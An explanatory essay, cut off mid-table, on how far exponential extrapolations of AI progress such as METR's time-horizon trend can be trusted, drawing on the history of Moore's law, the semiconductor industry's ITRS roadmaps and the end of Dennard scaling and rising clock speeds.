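# How trustworthy are exponential trend extrapolations for forecasting AI progress?

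## How an exponential forecast works, and how Moore revised his

An exponential trend is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. To extrapolate one, a forecaster measures the factor over past years and assumes it will stay the same. The semiconductor industry made forecasts this way for about fifty years, as do many current forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI). How much trust the AI forecasts deserve depends on how long exponential trends tend to last and whether a forecaster can foresee the end of one.

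A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a computer chip calculates by turning very large numbers of them on and off. An AI model is a program that computes its answers from a large set of adjustable numbers. Training automatically adjusts those numbers, using example data, until the answers improve. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare models.

The best-known exponential forecast in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is 4 minutes (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). METR found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every seven months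 since 2019 (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026). It extended that trend to predict that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take people a month.

Other writers extend the line. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the ten GPT models among METR's 32, fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons (at an 80% success rate), and extends it to the end of 2030. The data cover a little under seven years, and the extension covers five more.

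### The arithmetic of a straight line

If a quantity starts at y₀ and grows exponentially, its value after t years is

y(t) = y₀ · e^(kt) = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here k is the continuous growth rate and T is the doubling time in years, so T = ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k. The quantity grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 each year. A doubling time of two years means growth of 41% a year, not 50%, because the second year's growth builds on the first's. METR's doubling time of seven months means growth of about 228% a year.

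Taking logarithms of both sides gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Forecasters therefore plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. To make a forecast, they fit a starting level and a slope to the data, then extend the line on the assumption that the slope will stay the same.

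### Moore's forecast of 1965

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a California chip maker, when *Electronics* magazine asked him to forecast the next ten years of his industry. Fairchild had begun selling integrated circuits, which put several components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon. Integrated circuits cost more than equivalent circuits wired together from separate parts, and few customers outside the military wanted them.

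In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost per component, not the largest number that engineers could fit on a chip at any price. In a simple circuit, added components share the same silicon and package, so the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. Past a certain point, the added complexity ruins so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 components in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component.

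Moore got his long-range figure by drawing a line through five points. The first was Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959, which had a single component, or 2⁰. The last was a circuit of about sixty components, close to 2⁶, which Fairchild had in its laboratory in 1965 but was not yet selling. The points lay near a line that rose by one doubling a year. Moore extended the line another decade and reached 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 components, in 1975. The vertical axis showed only the exponents, and Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, admitted that this made it hard for readers to see that he was going from sixty components to sixty thousand.

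Moore thus forecast ten years ahead from six years of data. He also calculated that existing manufacturing tolerances allowed about a quarter of a million components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit on a quarter of a square inch without a new kind of process. His cost curves gave a slightly lower estimate of growth, from 50 components to 1,000 in five years, which is a factor of 20 compared with 32 for yearly doubling. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" than the short-term one. Long afterwards, in the Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore*, he was asked whether he had believed the trend would last ten years. He answered that he had no real feeling for its precision, and that his argument for cheap integrated circuits did not depend on precision.

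Moore's forecast was close. By 1975 Intel, which he had co-founded, had a memory chip with about 32,000 components. The lithography specialist Chris Mack writes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that Moore predicted a thousandfold increase and was off by a factor of two. The industry managed nine doublings in ten years, or one about every thirteen months.

Progress between 1965 and 1975 was less regular than Moore's famous plot suggests. Mollick (2006), a management scholar, points out in *Establishing Moore's Law* that Moore's updated graph contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that few products from those years came near the limit of what was possible, so plotting them would have put points below the line. He had also changed what he plotted, from the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component to the number on the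 most complex chips for sale. He treated the two as nearly the same because costs rise so steeply beyond the cheapest number that nobody builds chips far past it. Still, leaving out the points below a frontier makes the line straighter, so the 1975 endpoint is better evidence for the forecast than the smooth curve leading up to it.

### The revision of 1975

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, presented at an engineering conference, Moore (1975) examined why the line had been straight. He split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times as large. Their lines and spaces had shrunk from about 25 micrometers in 1961 to 5, and over the whole period finer features allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these two factors gave growth of 640 times, but yearly doubling over sixteen years meant growth of about 65,000 times, so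 a factor of roughly 100 remained. Moore attributed it to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he meant mainly reducing the silicon that held only insulation or wiring.

Factors that multiply become lengths that add on a logarithmic scale, so one can count each contribution in doublings:

| Source of growth | Increase, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20× | 4.3 | no reason to expect a change |
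| Finer dimensions | about 32× | 5.0 | no slowdown in the near future |
| Cleverness | about 100× | 6.6 | at most another 4×, or two doublings |
| All three | about 65,000× | 16 | doubling every two years |

The third row, cleverness, led Moore to revise his forecast. Intel's newest memory was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a chip that stores data as packets of electric charge and passes them from one location to the next. Its active areas lay side by side with almost nothing between them, so designers had almost no wasted space left to remove. Moore expected the other two factors to keep contributing, because increasing chip area depended on reducing defects, which he regarded as a matter of effort and money, and dimensions were still far from any physical limit. Without further gains from cleverness, about half the slope would remain, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen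 from one year to about two.

Moore's 1975 curve kept to yearly doubling for a while and settled on the new slope only around 1980, but the slope actually changed immediately. Moore (1995) explained the discrepancy in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*. In 1975 he knew that Intel had a larger CCD memory almost ready to announce and a still larger one in development, which would have kept the industry on the old line for several more years. Then engineers discovered that stray alpha particles from the packaging material could wipe out stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive to them, and the new memories never went on sale. "I knew too much", Moore wrote in *Moore's Law at 40*. His calculation had called for an immediate change of slope, but he had overruled it because of the products he expected.

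An error in the date of a trend break carries through the rest of the forecast. If the break comes in 1975 and the forecaster puts it in 1980, the forecast for 1980 is too high by a factor of 2⁵ / 2^2.5, or about 5.7. It stays too high by that factor in every later year, even though the slope is now right. On a logarithmic plot, the forecast and actual lines run parallel from 1980 and look close together.

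Moore also conceded in the 1995 paper that he had rounded the two size factors' share of past growth to half, when it was closer to 60%. Those factors alone imply a doubling about every 21 months, and he found that this slope, starting in 1975, matched the following twenty years better than the one he had published. Splitting the trend into its causes had given him nearly the right rate and the right date for the change in slope, but his inside knowledge of the next products led him to a less accurate date.

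Mollick gives Moore less credit. An insider at Intel could know that engineers were running out of clever designs, so the revision was in part a report of what Moore already knew. Mollick thinks the popular "Moore's law" (the name comes from Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech) looks accurate largely because people changed it whenever the industry changed, then remembered the successive versions as one. He fitted 43 memory chips, introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, and found growth of 31% a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". Those two figures agree only if 31% is the continuous rate k; compounded once a year, it would double the quantity in 31 months. He also measured transistors per square millimeter, which leaves out the growth in chip area. The comparison with Moore's two years is therefore loose, but it shows how much the phrase "Moore's law" leaves open to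 interpretation. The industry's shared roadmaps later turned the trend into a target, so its accuracy after that was no longer a test of prediction alone.

In a 2003 talk at a circuits conference, Moore attributed the version most people quote, a doubling every 18 months, to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House had converted the growth in components into growth in processor performance and judged that performance rose somewhat faster. Moore's own figure for Intel's processors was about 20 months. The doubling time matters a good deal over a decade, because doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

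### Why early data do not show the bend

Moore told the same audience that no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. The usual alternative is an S-curve, growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. The standard form is the logistic curve. It solves the equation

y′ = k · y · (1 − y/L)

where L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost that of pure exponential growth. The curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where y is half of L.

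Suppose three quantities all start at 1. The first doubles every period without limit. The other two follow logistic curves with the same initial growth rate k, but with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

| Period | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
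| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

Through period 5 the three curves agree to within about 3%, which is less than the measurement error in most data on technology. By period 12 the exponential is five times as high as the lower S-curve. A forecaster at period 5 has seen the quantity grow thirtyfold and still cannot tell whether the ceiling is 1,000 or 10,000, or whether there is one at all.

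*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) treats the problem in general. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth term but very little about the damping term that eventually stops the growth. Three exact measurements would in principle determine a whole logistic curve, but slight noise makes this impossible. For other S-curves, even perfect early data do not help. If damping starts only once the quantity reaches half its ceiling, growth until then is purely exponential, and infinitely many noise-free observations from that period would fit every ceiling equally well. Choosing the logistic formula anyway produces a definite answer whose precision comes from the formula rather than the data.

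Fitting an S-curve is therefore not a safe way to correct the optimism of a straight line. Sandberg and colleagues observe that such fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present, whenever they are made. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes a similar bias in which the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. Since the 1950s, forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak in world oil production, arguing soundly that oil is finite, but production kept rising. A peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, but fourteen months later the count was at least ten times as high.

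The same dispute has arisen over AI progress. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found an inflection point at June 6, 2025, about five months before the newest model in their data was released. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either curve. Given the known bias, an inflection point just before the end of the data is weak evidence of a slowdown. METR's plot, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reproduces up to May 2026, still shows an exponential increase.

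A straight line through past data is weak evidence that a trend will continue. In his 1975 talk, Moore said that wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, had grown about as fast as the chips and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague later calculated that this trend would lead to a wafer 57 inches across in 2000. When Moore told the story in *Moore's Law at 40*, the industry was using wafers of 300 millimeters, about 12 inches. In the same 1975 talk, he foresaw a break in the growth of components per chip, which he could not have found by fitting a curve to his data. He foresaw it by examining each cause of that growth and asking how much room it had left.

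### Inputs, outputs and the ratio between them

The choice of what to plot matters as much as the method of plotting it. Input trends measure resources, such as money or computing power, and output trends measure results, such as the number of transistors shipped or the tasks an AI model can do. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio trend, such as the price of a transistor or the computing power needed to reach a given benchmark score.

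Moore liked to show the trends in the chip industry's revenue, the number of transistors shipped and the average price of a transistor. In the figures he gave in 2003, yearly revenue had grown 80-fold over 35 years and the number of transistors shipped per year about 300-million-fold. He divided revenue by transistors shipped to estimate that the average price had fallen from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, noted that the drop in revenue after 1984 looks slight on a logarithmic plot, though Intel lost a third of its workforce because of it. The curve of transistors shipped showed no such drop.

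In an exponential trend, the continuous growth rate of output equals the growth rate of input plus the growth rate of output per unit of input. Measured in logarithms, rising revenue accounts for a little over a fifth of the growth in transistors shipped, and falling prices account for the rest. If customers' spending had stayed flat and prices had kept falling as before, most of the growth would still have occurred. In practice, the falling prices depended on factories that the growing revenue paid for, so the two were never fully separate. An output trend that comes mostly from rising spending slows sharply as soon as spending levels off. A plot of AI abilities against time does not show whether the growth comes mostly from rising spending or from getting more for each dollar.

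Separate trends also have to be consistent with one another. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore recalled a 1964 panel of semiconductor executives. One forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year (a gate is a small circuit that performs one logical step), another that a single wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts imply that the entire industry would make 3,000 wafers a year for $30,000. Moore had found the forecast of 750 million gates the most perceptive, but it was far too low and turned out to be the worst of the three.

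Trends measured in money have a ceiling that is fairly easy to find. In his 1995 paper, Moore extrapolated the semiconductor industry's revenue as a share of world economic output. On that trend, the share would rise from about 0.1% in 1986 to 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025, and 100% by the middle of the century. He did not know where the growth would stop, but he would have been surprised by a share much above 1%. The price of a typical piece of production equipment had also risen from about $12,000 in 1968 toward $12 million, and he had come to think that finance would determine the pace of technical progress.

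## How the chip industry's roadmaps kept the trend going

Moore made his 1965 and 1975 forecasts on his own, but from 1992 the chip industry published joint forecasts in a document called the roadmap, which set out what manufacturing would require over the next 15 years. Hundreds of engineers wrote it, and companies and governments used it to decide where to spend research money, so it could help bring about the progress it forecast.

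### From a US consortium to an international roadmap

The roadmap grew out of a trade crisis. In 1985 Japanese companies made 92% of the DRAMs (the standard memory chips in computers) sold in the United States, according to *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023). Paolo Gargini worked at Intel and later chaired the international roadmap. In 1987 the US government and 14 American chip companies founded a research consortium, SEMATECH, and each side contributed $100 million a year. The consortium stalled at first because no member wanted to share its manufacturing secrets. By about 1990 it had turned to a problem they all had, which was that American makers of production equipment had fallen behind their Japanese rivals.

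Improving equipment for a whole industry meant agreeing on what the industry would need and when. In *International Technology Roadmaps*, William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1992, and Thomas Seidel, who had helped lead its early workshops, describe how this planning developed. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee brought nearly 100 people to a workshop called Microtech 2000 to consider whether American companies could manufacture chips with 0.12-micrometer features by 2000, roughly one generation ahead of existing forecasts. Many in the industry thought the technology could move that fast but questioned whether the gain would justify the cost.

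The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, then took over the planning and put Gordon Moore in charge of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people met at a workshop in Irving, Texas, and agreed on the first full roadmap, which ran to 2007. Moore, who had first described the trend, was the workshop's general chair and so led the first effort to plan the industry around it. The roadmap became the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS), with new editions in 1994 and 1997.

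By the late 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers operated worldwide. In April 1998 the American association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Until the ITRS ended in 2016, its organizers aimed to publish a new edition in odd years and a smaller update in even years. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) counts 839 volunteer experts, including 324 from the United States, 222 from Japan and 161 from Taiwan. A little over half worked for chip makers, and most of the others came from suppliers, universities and research institutes.

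Antitrust authorities might normally object to competitors agreeing on when to introduce new technology, but a 1980s US law gave registered research consortia limited immunity (Flamm 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*).

### Why suppliers and rivals followed the dates

Chip factories print circuits by lithography. A machine projects light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating. To print smaller features, a factory may need a new machine, a new coating and more accurate masks. It also needs instruments that can measure the result, and designers need software that can handle more transistors. Separate companies develop many of these products over several years, and each is of little use until the others are ready.

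Suppose a lithography company finishes its machine two years before anyone sells a suitable coating. It has spent its research money early and can't yet sell the machine. If every supplier fears this, each has a reason to wait for the others. A shared target date reduces the risk, because each supplier can start investing years ahead with some confidence that the rest will be ready too.

The roadmap's tables put this coordination into practice. Working groups tied their detailed requirements to a few main quantities, such as the length of a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off). If the coordinating committee moved the date for one of these quantities forward by a year, the requirements tied to it moved too, unless the working group decided otherwise. Spencer and Seidel report that the 1992 roadmap also divided up the target cost of processing a square centimeter of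 silicon, allotting 35% to lithography. So a supplier could see when customers would want its product, how well it had to perform and roughly what they could afford to pay.

Competition discouraged companies from slowing down. Each new generation of manufacturing required so much research and equipment that some in the industry repeatedly called for a longer interval between generations, to improve profits. According to Flamm, these calls failed because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers to a rival that kept going. The roadmap also gave dates for the leading companies rather than the average one, so a company that planned to match it exactly was planning to be among the first. The roadmap's 2001 edition counted a technology as in production once two companies were each making 10,000 chips a month with it.

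### Red bricks

The roadmap's tables used color to show how close each requirement was to a solution. White meant manufacturers knew a solution and were refining it, yellow meant they knew one, and red meant nobody knew one fit for manufacturing. Engineers called a red entry a "red brick" and a year in which red entries filled the table the "red brick wall".

The 2001 ITRS uses red in its tables for two kinds of entries. For some, the experts expected the industry to reach the value, though perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed method. For others, they expected the industry never to reach it, either because engineers would find a way around the requirement or because progress would stop. The document warns that some readers treated every number as certain, whatever its color, and calls this "a serious mistake".

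Andrew Kahng, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, chaired the roadmap's design group. In a talk to students, *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002) defined a red brick first as a requirement with no known solution. He also defined it as "something that REQUIRES billions of dollars in R&D investment", which would make calling a requirement a red brick partly a request for money.

In the 1999 edition of the roadmap, the experts warned of a barrier at feature sizes of 100 nanometers, which they expected the industry to reach by 2005. Two years later, they moved that date up to 2003 because manufacturers were shrinking features faster than planned. The industry then passed 100 nanometers without stopping.

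Some of the solutions did arrive late. The 2001 edition projected that chips would need a better insulating material under the gate from around 2005, starting with low-power chips, and that manufacturers would adopt new transistor shapes by about 2007. One of these was the FinFET, in which the current flows through a thin raised fin. According to Gargini, the new insulator reached manufacturing in 2007 and the FinFET in 2011. Red bricks were useful for showing where research was needed, but they were unreliable evidence that the trend was about to end, because engineers normally didn't know how they would solve problems five years ahead.

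### Requirement and prediction

Kahng listed "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions in the roadmap. A requirement is what the industry must achieve by a given year to stay on the trend, while a prediction is what someone expects it to achieve. The roadmap printed one number for both. The 2001 edition says it was compiled "in the spirit of a challenge", to work out what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law, but it also describes its dates as current best estimates.

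The committee chose demanding targets because working groups tended to be cautious about their own specialties. The 2001 edition describes the overall targets as a "top-down business incentive" to balance that caution. This was sensible management, but it made the published numbers less reliable as predictions. When a specialist doubted that some part would be ready, the committee's target pushed the published number away from the specialist's estimate.

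The roadmap's long-range trend was an assumption. Spencer and Seidel write that many experts doubted, in 1994, that chip complexity could continue to quadruple every three years for another 15 years. But the participants did not agree on how to model a slowdown, so the coordinating committee extended the trend. Kahng compared the roadmap to a car whose drivers looked mostly in the rear-view mirror, with Moore's law as the destination. The agreement of hundreds of experts on the later dates is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, because they had mainly worked out what continued growth would require, without first judging independently whether growth would continue. One resulting forecast put processor clock speeds near 29 gigahertz in 2016, which the industry never approached.

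### The dates that kept moving forward

The roadmap's most prominent numbers were the dates of technology nodes, the successive generations of chip manufacturing. At the time, a node's name referred to a real measurement, which in the ITRS was the half-pitch of a DRAM, or half the distance from one metal line to the next. Each node shrank lengths to about 0.7 times their previous size, which roughly halved the area of a component (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

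Before the roadmap, a new node had typically arrived every three years, as Flamm (2004) explains in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*. The 1994 edition kept that pace. When Spencer took over SEMATECH in 1992, however, the consortium had adopted a goal of cutting its members' interval to two years. The table compares the planned dates for each node with the year the industry reached it. A dash means the document gives no date or the industry had already reached the node.

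| Feature size | Microtech 2000 target (1991) | 1994 edition | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | – | – | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 | – | 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2000 (for 120 nm) | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 100 nm | – | 2007 | 2005 | 2003 | |
| 70 nm | – | 2010 | 2008 | 2006 | |

The 1994 edition's dates were one year too late for the first node, two for the second and three for the third. The error grew because the edition assumed the wrong rate of shrinkage, whereas Moore's misdated break of 1975 had produced an error of constant size. According to Kahng's slides, shrinking lengths to 0.7 times their previous size every three years reduces them by 10.9% a year, and doing so every two years reduces them by 15.9%. By 2001 manufacturers had reached 130 nanometers when the 1994 edition called for 180, so almost twice as many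 components could fit in the same area. The table probably understates the acceleration, because the 1994 dates refer to first shipment and those in the later documents refer to volume production, which comes afterwards.

The 1997 edition took some of this into account. Flamm reports that it kept the two-year interval for the step to 180 nanometers, which scheduled that step for 1999. But by 1998 the industry was at least a year ahead of the 1997 schedule, according to *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the main tables of the ITRS's 2000 update.

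Each time, the experts expected the faster pace to end almost immediately. In the 1999 edition they scheduled 180 nanometers for 1999 and 130 for 2002, a return to a three-year cycle. In the 2000 update they moved 130 nanometers up to 2001 and drew up three scenarios for the following years, which all returned to a three-year cycle and differed mainly in how soon the next nodes would arrive. The most aggressive, which the committee called the "best-case opportunity", put 90 nanometers in 2004. A year later that became the official date, again with three-year steps to follow. Kahng's summary slide states that the DRAM half-pitch should return to a three-year cycle after 2001, then adds, "so we have said before". In 2009 Flamm wrote that the industry had continued to introduce nodes every two years.

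It was reasonable to expect a return to the long-run average after a few unusually fast years. Still, the roadmap's experts repeatedly made an error similar to that of S-curve fits, which tend to predict a slowdown too early. They did so without fitting a curve and despite knowing the technology in great detail.

The Microtech 2000 target was ambitious, and many in the industry considered it uneconomic, but it turned out to be a better forecast than the consensus published three years later. Its dates were a year too early for every node, but it was right that nodes would arrive two years apart. The one-year error may partly reflect a different definition of a node's date, since the workshop aimed for early production by 2000.

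### Did the roadmap cause the trend?

Many writers have called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, a description already in use when Schaller wrote *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (1996). On this account, companies believed the forecast, invested to meet it and so made it true. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes a related view from a writer named Brock, who compares the trend to an act of Congress. In Brock's view, the industry's leading institutions in effect "legislated" the trend because they needed a way to coordinate many interdependent steps. The historian Christophe Lécuyer treats Moore's law as a managerial tool that executives used to direct work inside their own companies.

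Others think the trend would have happened anyway. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, thinks it is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people could do little to speed it up. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents a similar argument, with falling costs in solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing as examples. In this view, Soviet engineers cut off from the West would also have reduced costs exponentially, though perhaps at a different pace.

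Components per chip had grown exponentially for three decades before the roadmap began in 1992, so the roadmap can't explain the whole trend. Moore told Mollick he did not think anybody was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. Mollick attributes the steady pace after 1975 largely to Japanese competition, and his main example is the 64K DRAM, a memory chip that stored about 64,000 bits. American companies tried to use techniques meant for the next generation, ran into problems and fell behind. Previously such a delay would have held back the whole generation of chips, because few other companies could supply the market. But Japanese companies improved their existing designs and released the chip on schedule, almost two years before most of the Americans.

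The Japanese companies in this example had caught up through a joint research program that ran from 1976 to 1979, and their government paid 40% of the cost. Coordination was already helping to maintain the pace, though not yet through a public schedule, so the example does not show that markets alone were enough.

The acceleration of the 1990s is harder to explain on Kelly's view. If the materials set the pace, it should not have changed soon after an industry consortium set out to change it. Flamm credits the roadmap with part of the acceleration, but he also points to stronger global competition. According to Gargini, Intel decided in 1989, before the first roadmap existed, to introduce new manufacturing technology every two years. Its factories saved a year per generation by copying the development group's process without changes. That supports the idea of a managerial tool. But Intel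 was about four years behind the Japanese at the time, and Gargini says it remained behind the leading edge through the 1990s, so its schedule alone cannot explain why the leaders sped up.

Nodes arrived earlier than the roadmap forecast, and they kept doing so after each revision. This pattern fits companies competing to be first better than companies simply carrying out the published forecast. A company that knew when its rivals expected to be ready had a reason to be ready sooner, and its suppliers were already preparing for the published date. The roadmap may have fulfilled SEMATECH's two-year goal even though its own three-year forecasts were wrong.

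It is still unknown how much of the acceleration came from the roadmap and how much from competition. By 1998 all the major chip-producing regions had joined a single roadmap, so there was no comparable industry without one. The people who tell this history also took part in it. Spencer ran SEMATECH, Gargini chaired the ITRS, and Flamm, as a government official, helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies. In a later paper, Flamm describes Moore's prediction as a way of coordinating the industry, at first informally and then formally. This is probably the best-supported account, because it is consistent with competition starting the trend and the roadmap helping to maintain and accelerate it.

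A shared target can affect when companies invest, which problems they work on first and whether their products are ready at the same time. It can also attract public money. According to Gargini, after the ITRS set out the need for new materials and transistors, the US government allocated more than $400 million to nanotechnology research in 2001, and other governments soon spent similar amounts. But a target cannot make a physical process possible. Engineers had to discover that the new insulator and the FinFET worked. When SEMATECH declined to build prototypes, the Belgian research center IMEC demonstrated them.

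Setting a target also doesn't make the next factory affordable. In the foreword to the 2001 edition, the sponsors wrote that no single company could easily support the growing research costs, and they called for the industry to share them. According to the introduction, most people in the industry found it hard to imagine how they could afford another 15 years of rising equipment and factory costs.

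## Processor clock speed and the roadmap's failed forecasts

The roadmap's experts repeatedly forecast that new technology nodes would arrive later than they did, but they overestimated future processor clock speeds, and by a much larger margin. A processor's clock is a regular electrical pulse that times its operations, and its speed is measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of pulses per second. For decades each new generation of chips had a faster clock, so old programs ran faster on new machines without any changes. Around 2004 this growth nearly stopped, even though manufacturers kept shrinking transistors.

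The forecasts failed because of heat. Engineers had known about the underlying physical problem for thirty years, and the roadmap's experts described it in the same documents where they forecast much faster clocks.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. The transistor becomes faster, while the power per unit of chip area stays constant. This rule is called Dennard scaling, and it follows from the formula for the power a circuit uses when it switches:

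P = C · V² · f

Here C is the capacitance (the charge the circuit stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the frequency. Suppose engineers divide the voltage and every length in a transistor, including the thickness of the insulator under its gate, by a factor κ.

- Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. The area falls by κ² and the thickness by κ, so C falls by κ.
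- The switching time is the charge the transistor must move, C · V, divided by the current. The charge falls by κ². The current falls only by κ, because the thinner insulator raises it by κ while the lower voltage reduces it by κ². Switching time therefore falls by κ, and the frequency can rise by κ.
- Power per transistor changes by (1/κ) · (1/κ²) · κ = 1/κ².
- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² times as many fit on the same silicon. Power per unit of area changes by κ² · (1/κ²) = 1.

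A new node usually shrank lengths to 0.7 times their previous size, so κ is about 1.4. The table compares Dennard's rule with two departures from it. The last column uses the historical rates for voltage and frequency from the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the roadmap chapter on types of chips.

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Constant voltage | Industry's record to 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
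| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7× | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Voltage | 0.7× | 1× | 0.85× |
| Frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× | 2× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× | 1× |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Power per unit of area | 1× | 2× | 2× |

So the industry was already breaking Dennard's rule while clock speeds were growing fastest. Voltage fell too slowly and frequency rose too quickly, so each generation gave off about twice as much heat per unit of area as the last if its transistors were equally busy. The industry had also broken the rule earlier. According to the National Academies, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts in the late 1980s and early 1990s because of the systems around the chips, so power density should have risen then.

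Early processors used only a few watts, which left plenty of room for power use to increase. The industry was using up that margin, which a plot of clock speed did not show, so its past success in breaking the rule was poor evidence that it could continue.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. The current it then carries depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold or accept a slower transistor. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially but does not reach zero. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to drop by at least 60 millivolts to cut the current to a tenth. The heat energy of the electrons sets this minimum, so shrinking the transistor does not change it. Each time designers lower the threshold by 60 to 100 millivolts,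 a switched-off transistor leaks about ten times as much current.

Dennard and his colleagues warned in 1974 that a transistor's behavior below its threshold voltage "does not scale as desired", but the leakage hardly mattered while voltages were high. Sebastian Nickel, who studied how successive editions of the roadmap treated the problem, quotes their warning in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*

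The device table in Kahng's 2002 talk projects that the threshold voltage of high-performance transistors would fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2013, and that leakage would rise a thousandfold by 2016. A transistor with such a low threshold conducts substantial current even when it is switched off. Current also leaked through the insulator under the gate, which had become less than 2 nanometers thick, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. The new insulating material that reached factories in 2007 reduced the leakage through the gate but did little about the leakage through switched-off transistors.

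Designers therefore stopped lowering the voltage. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) listed a supply of 1.1 volts for high-performance chips in 2001 and forecast 0.7 volts in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) still listed 1.1 volts for 2007. It forecast 0.8 volts in 2016 and 0.5 only after 2022.

With the voltage fixed, each new generation puts 1.4 times as much capacitance on the same area of silicon. If the transistors switch in the same share of clock cycles as before, the chip gives off 1.4 times as much heat at the old frequency, and twice as much if the frequency rises with the speed of the transistors. Designers can raise the frequency further by raising the voltage, but power grows with the square of the voltage (Naffziger, 2006). If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the frequency, a 10% faster clock needs 33% more power.

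Uneven manufacturing tightened the limit. In an example from Naffziger's slides, chips' top speeds varied by a factor of 1.25 and their leakage by a factor of more than three.

Better cooling could have raised the limit, but at greater expense. According to a passage from the 2007 roadmap that Nickel quotes, processor makers had by then settled on a maximum of about 120 watts because of packaging and cooling costs and the need for reliability. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), edited by Fuller and Millett, reports that methods of supplying power and cooling chips were not improving quickly, so power had come to limit how much performance many computers could offer per dollar.

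### The forecasts and the chips

The 2001 edition of the roadmap forecast that on-chip clock speed would rise from 1.684 GHz in 2001 to 6.739 GHz in 2007 and 28.751 GHz in 2016. In 2007 the experts reset the forecast to start at 4.7 GHz and cut its long-range growth from about 17% to about 8% a year. The table's last column gives the top speed Intel advertised for one of its fastest desktop processors of the time.

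| Year | Forecast in 2001 | Forecast in 2007 | Intel desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | – | 2.0 GHz (Pentium 4) |
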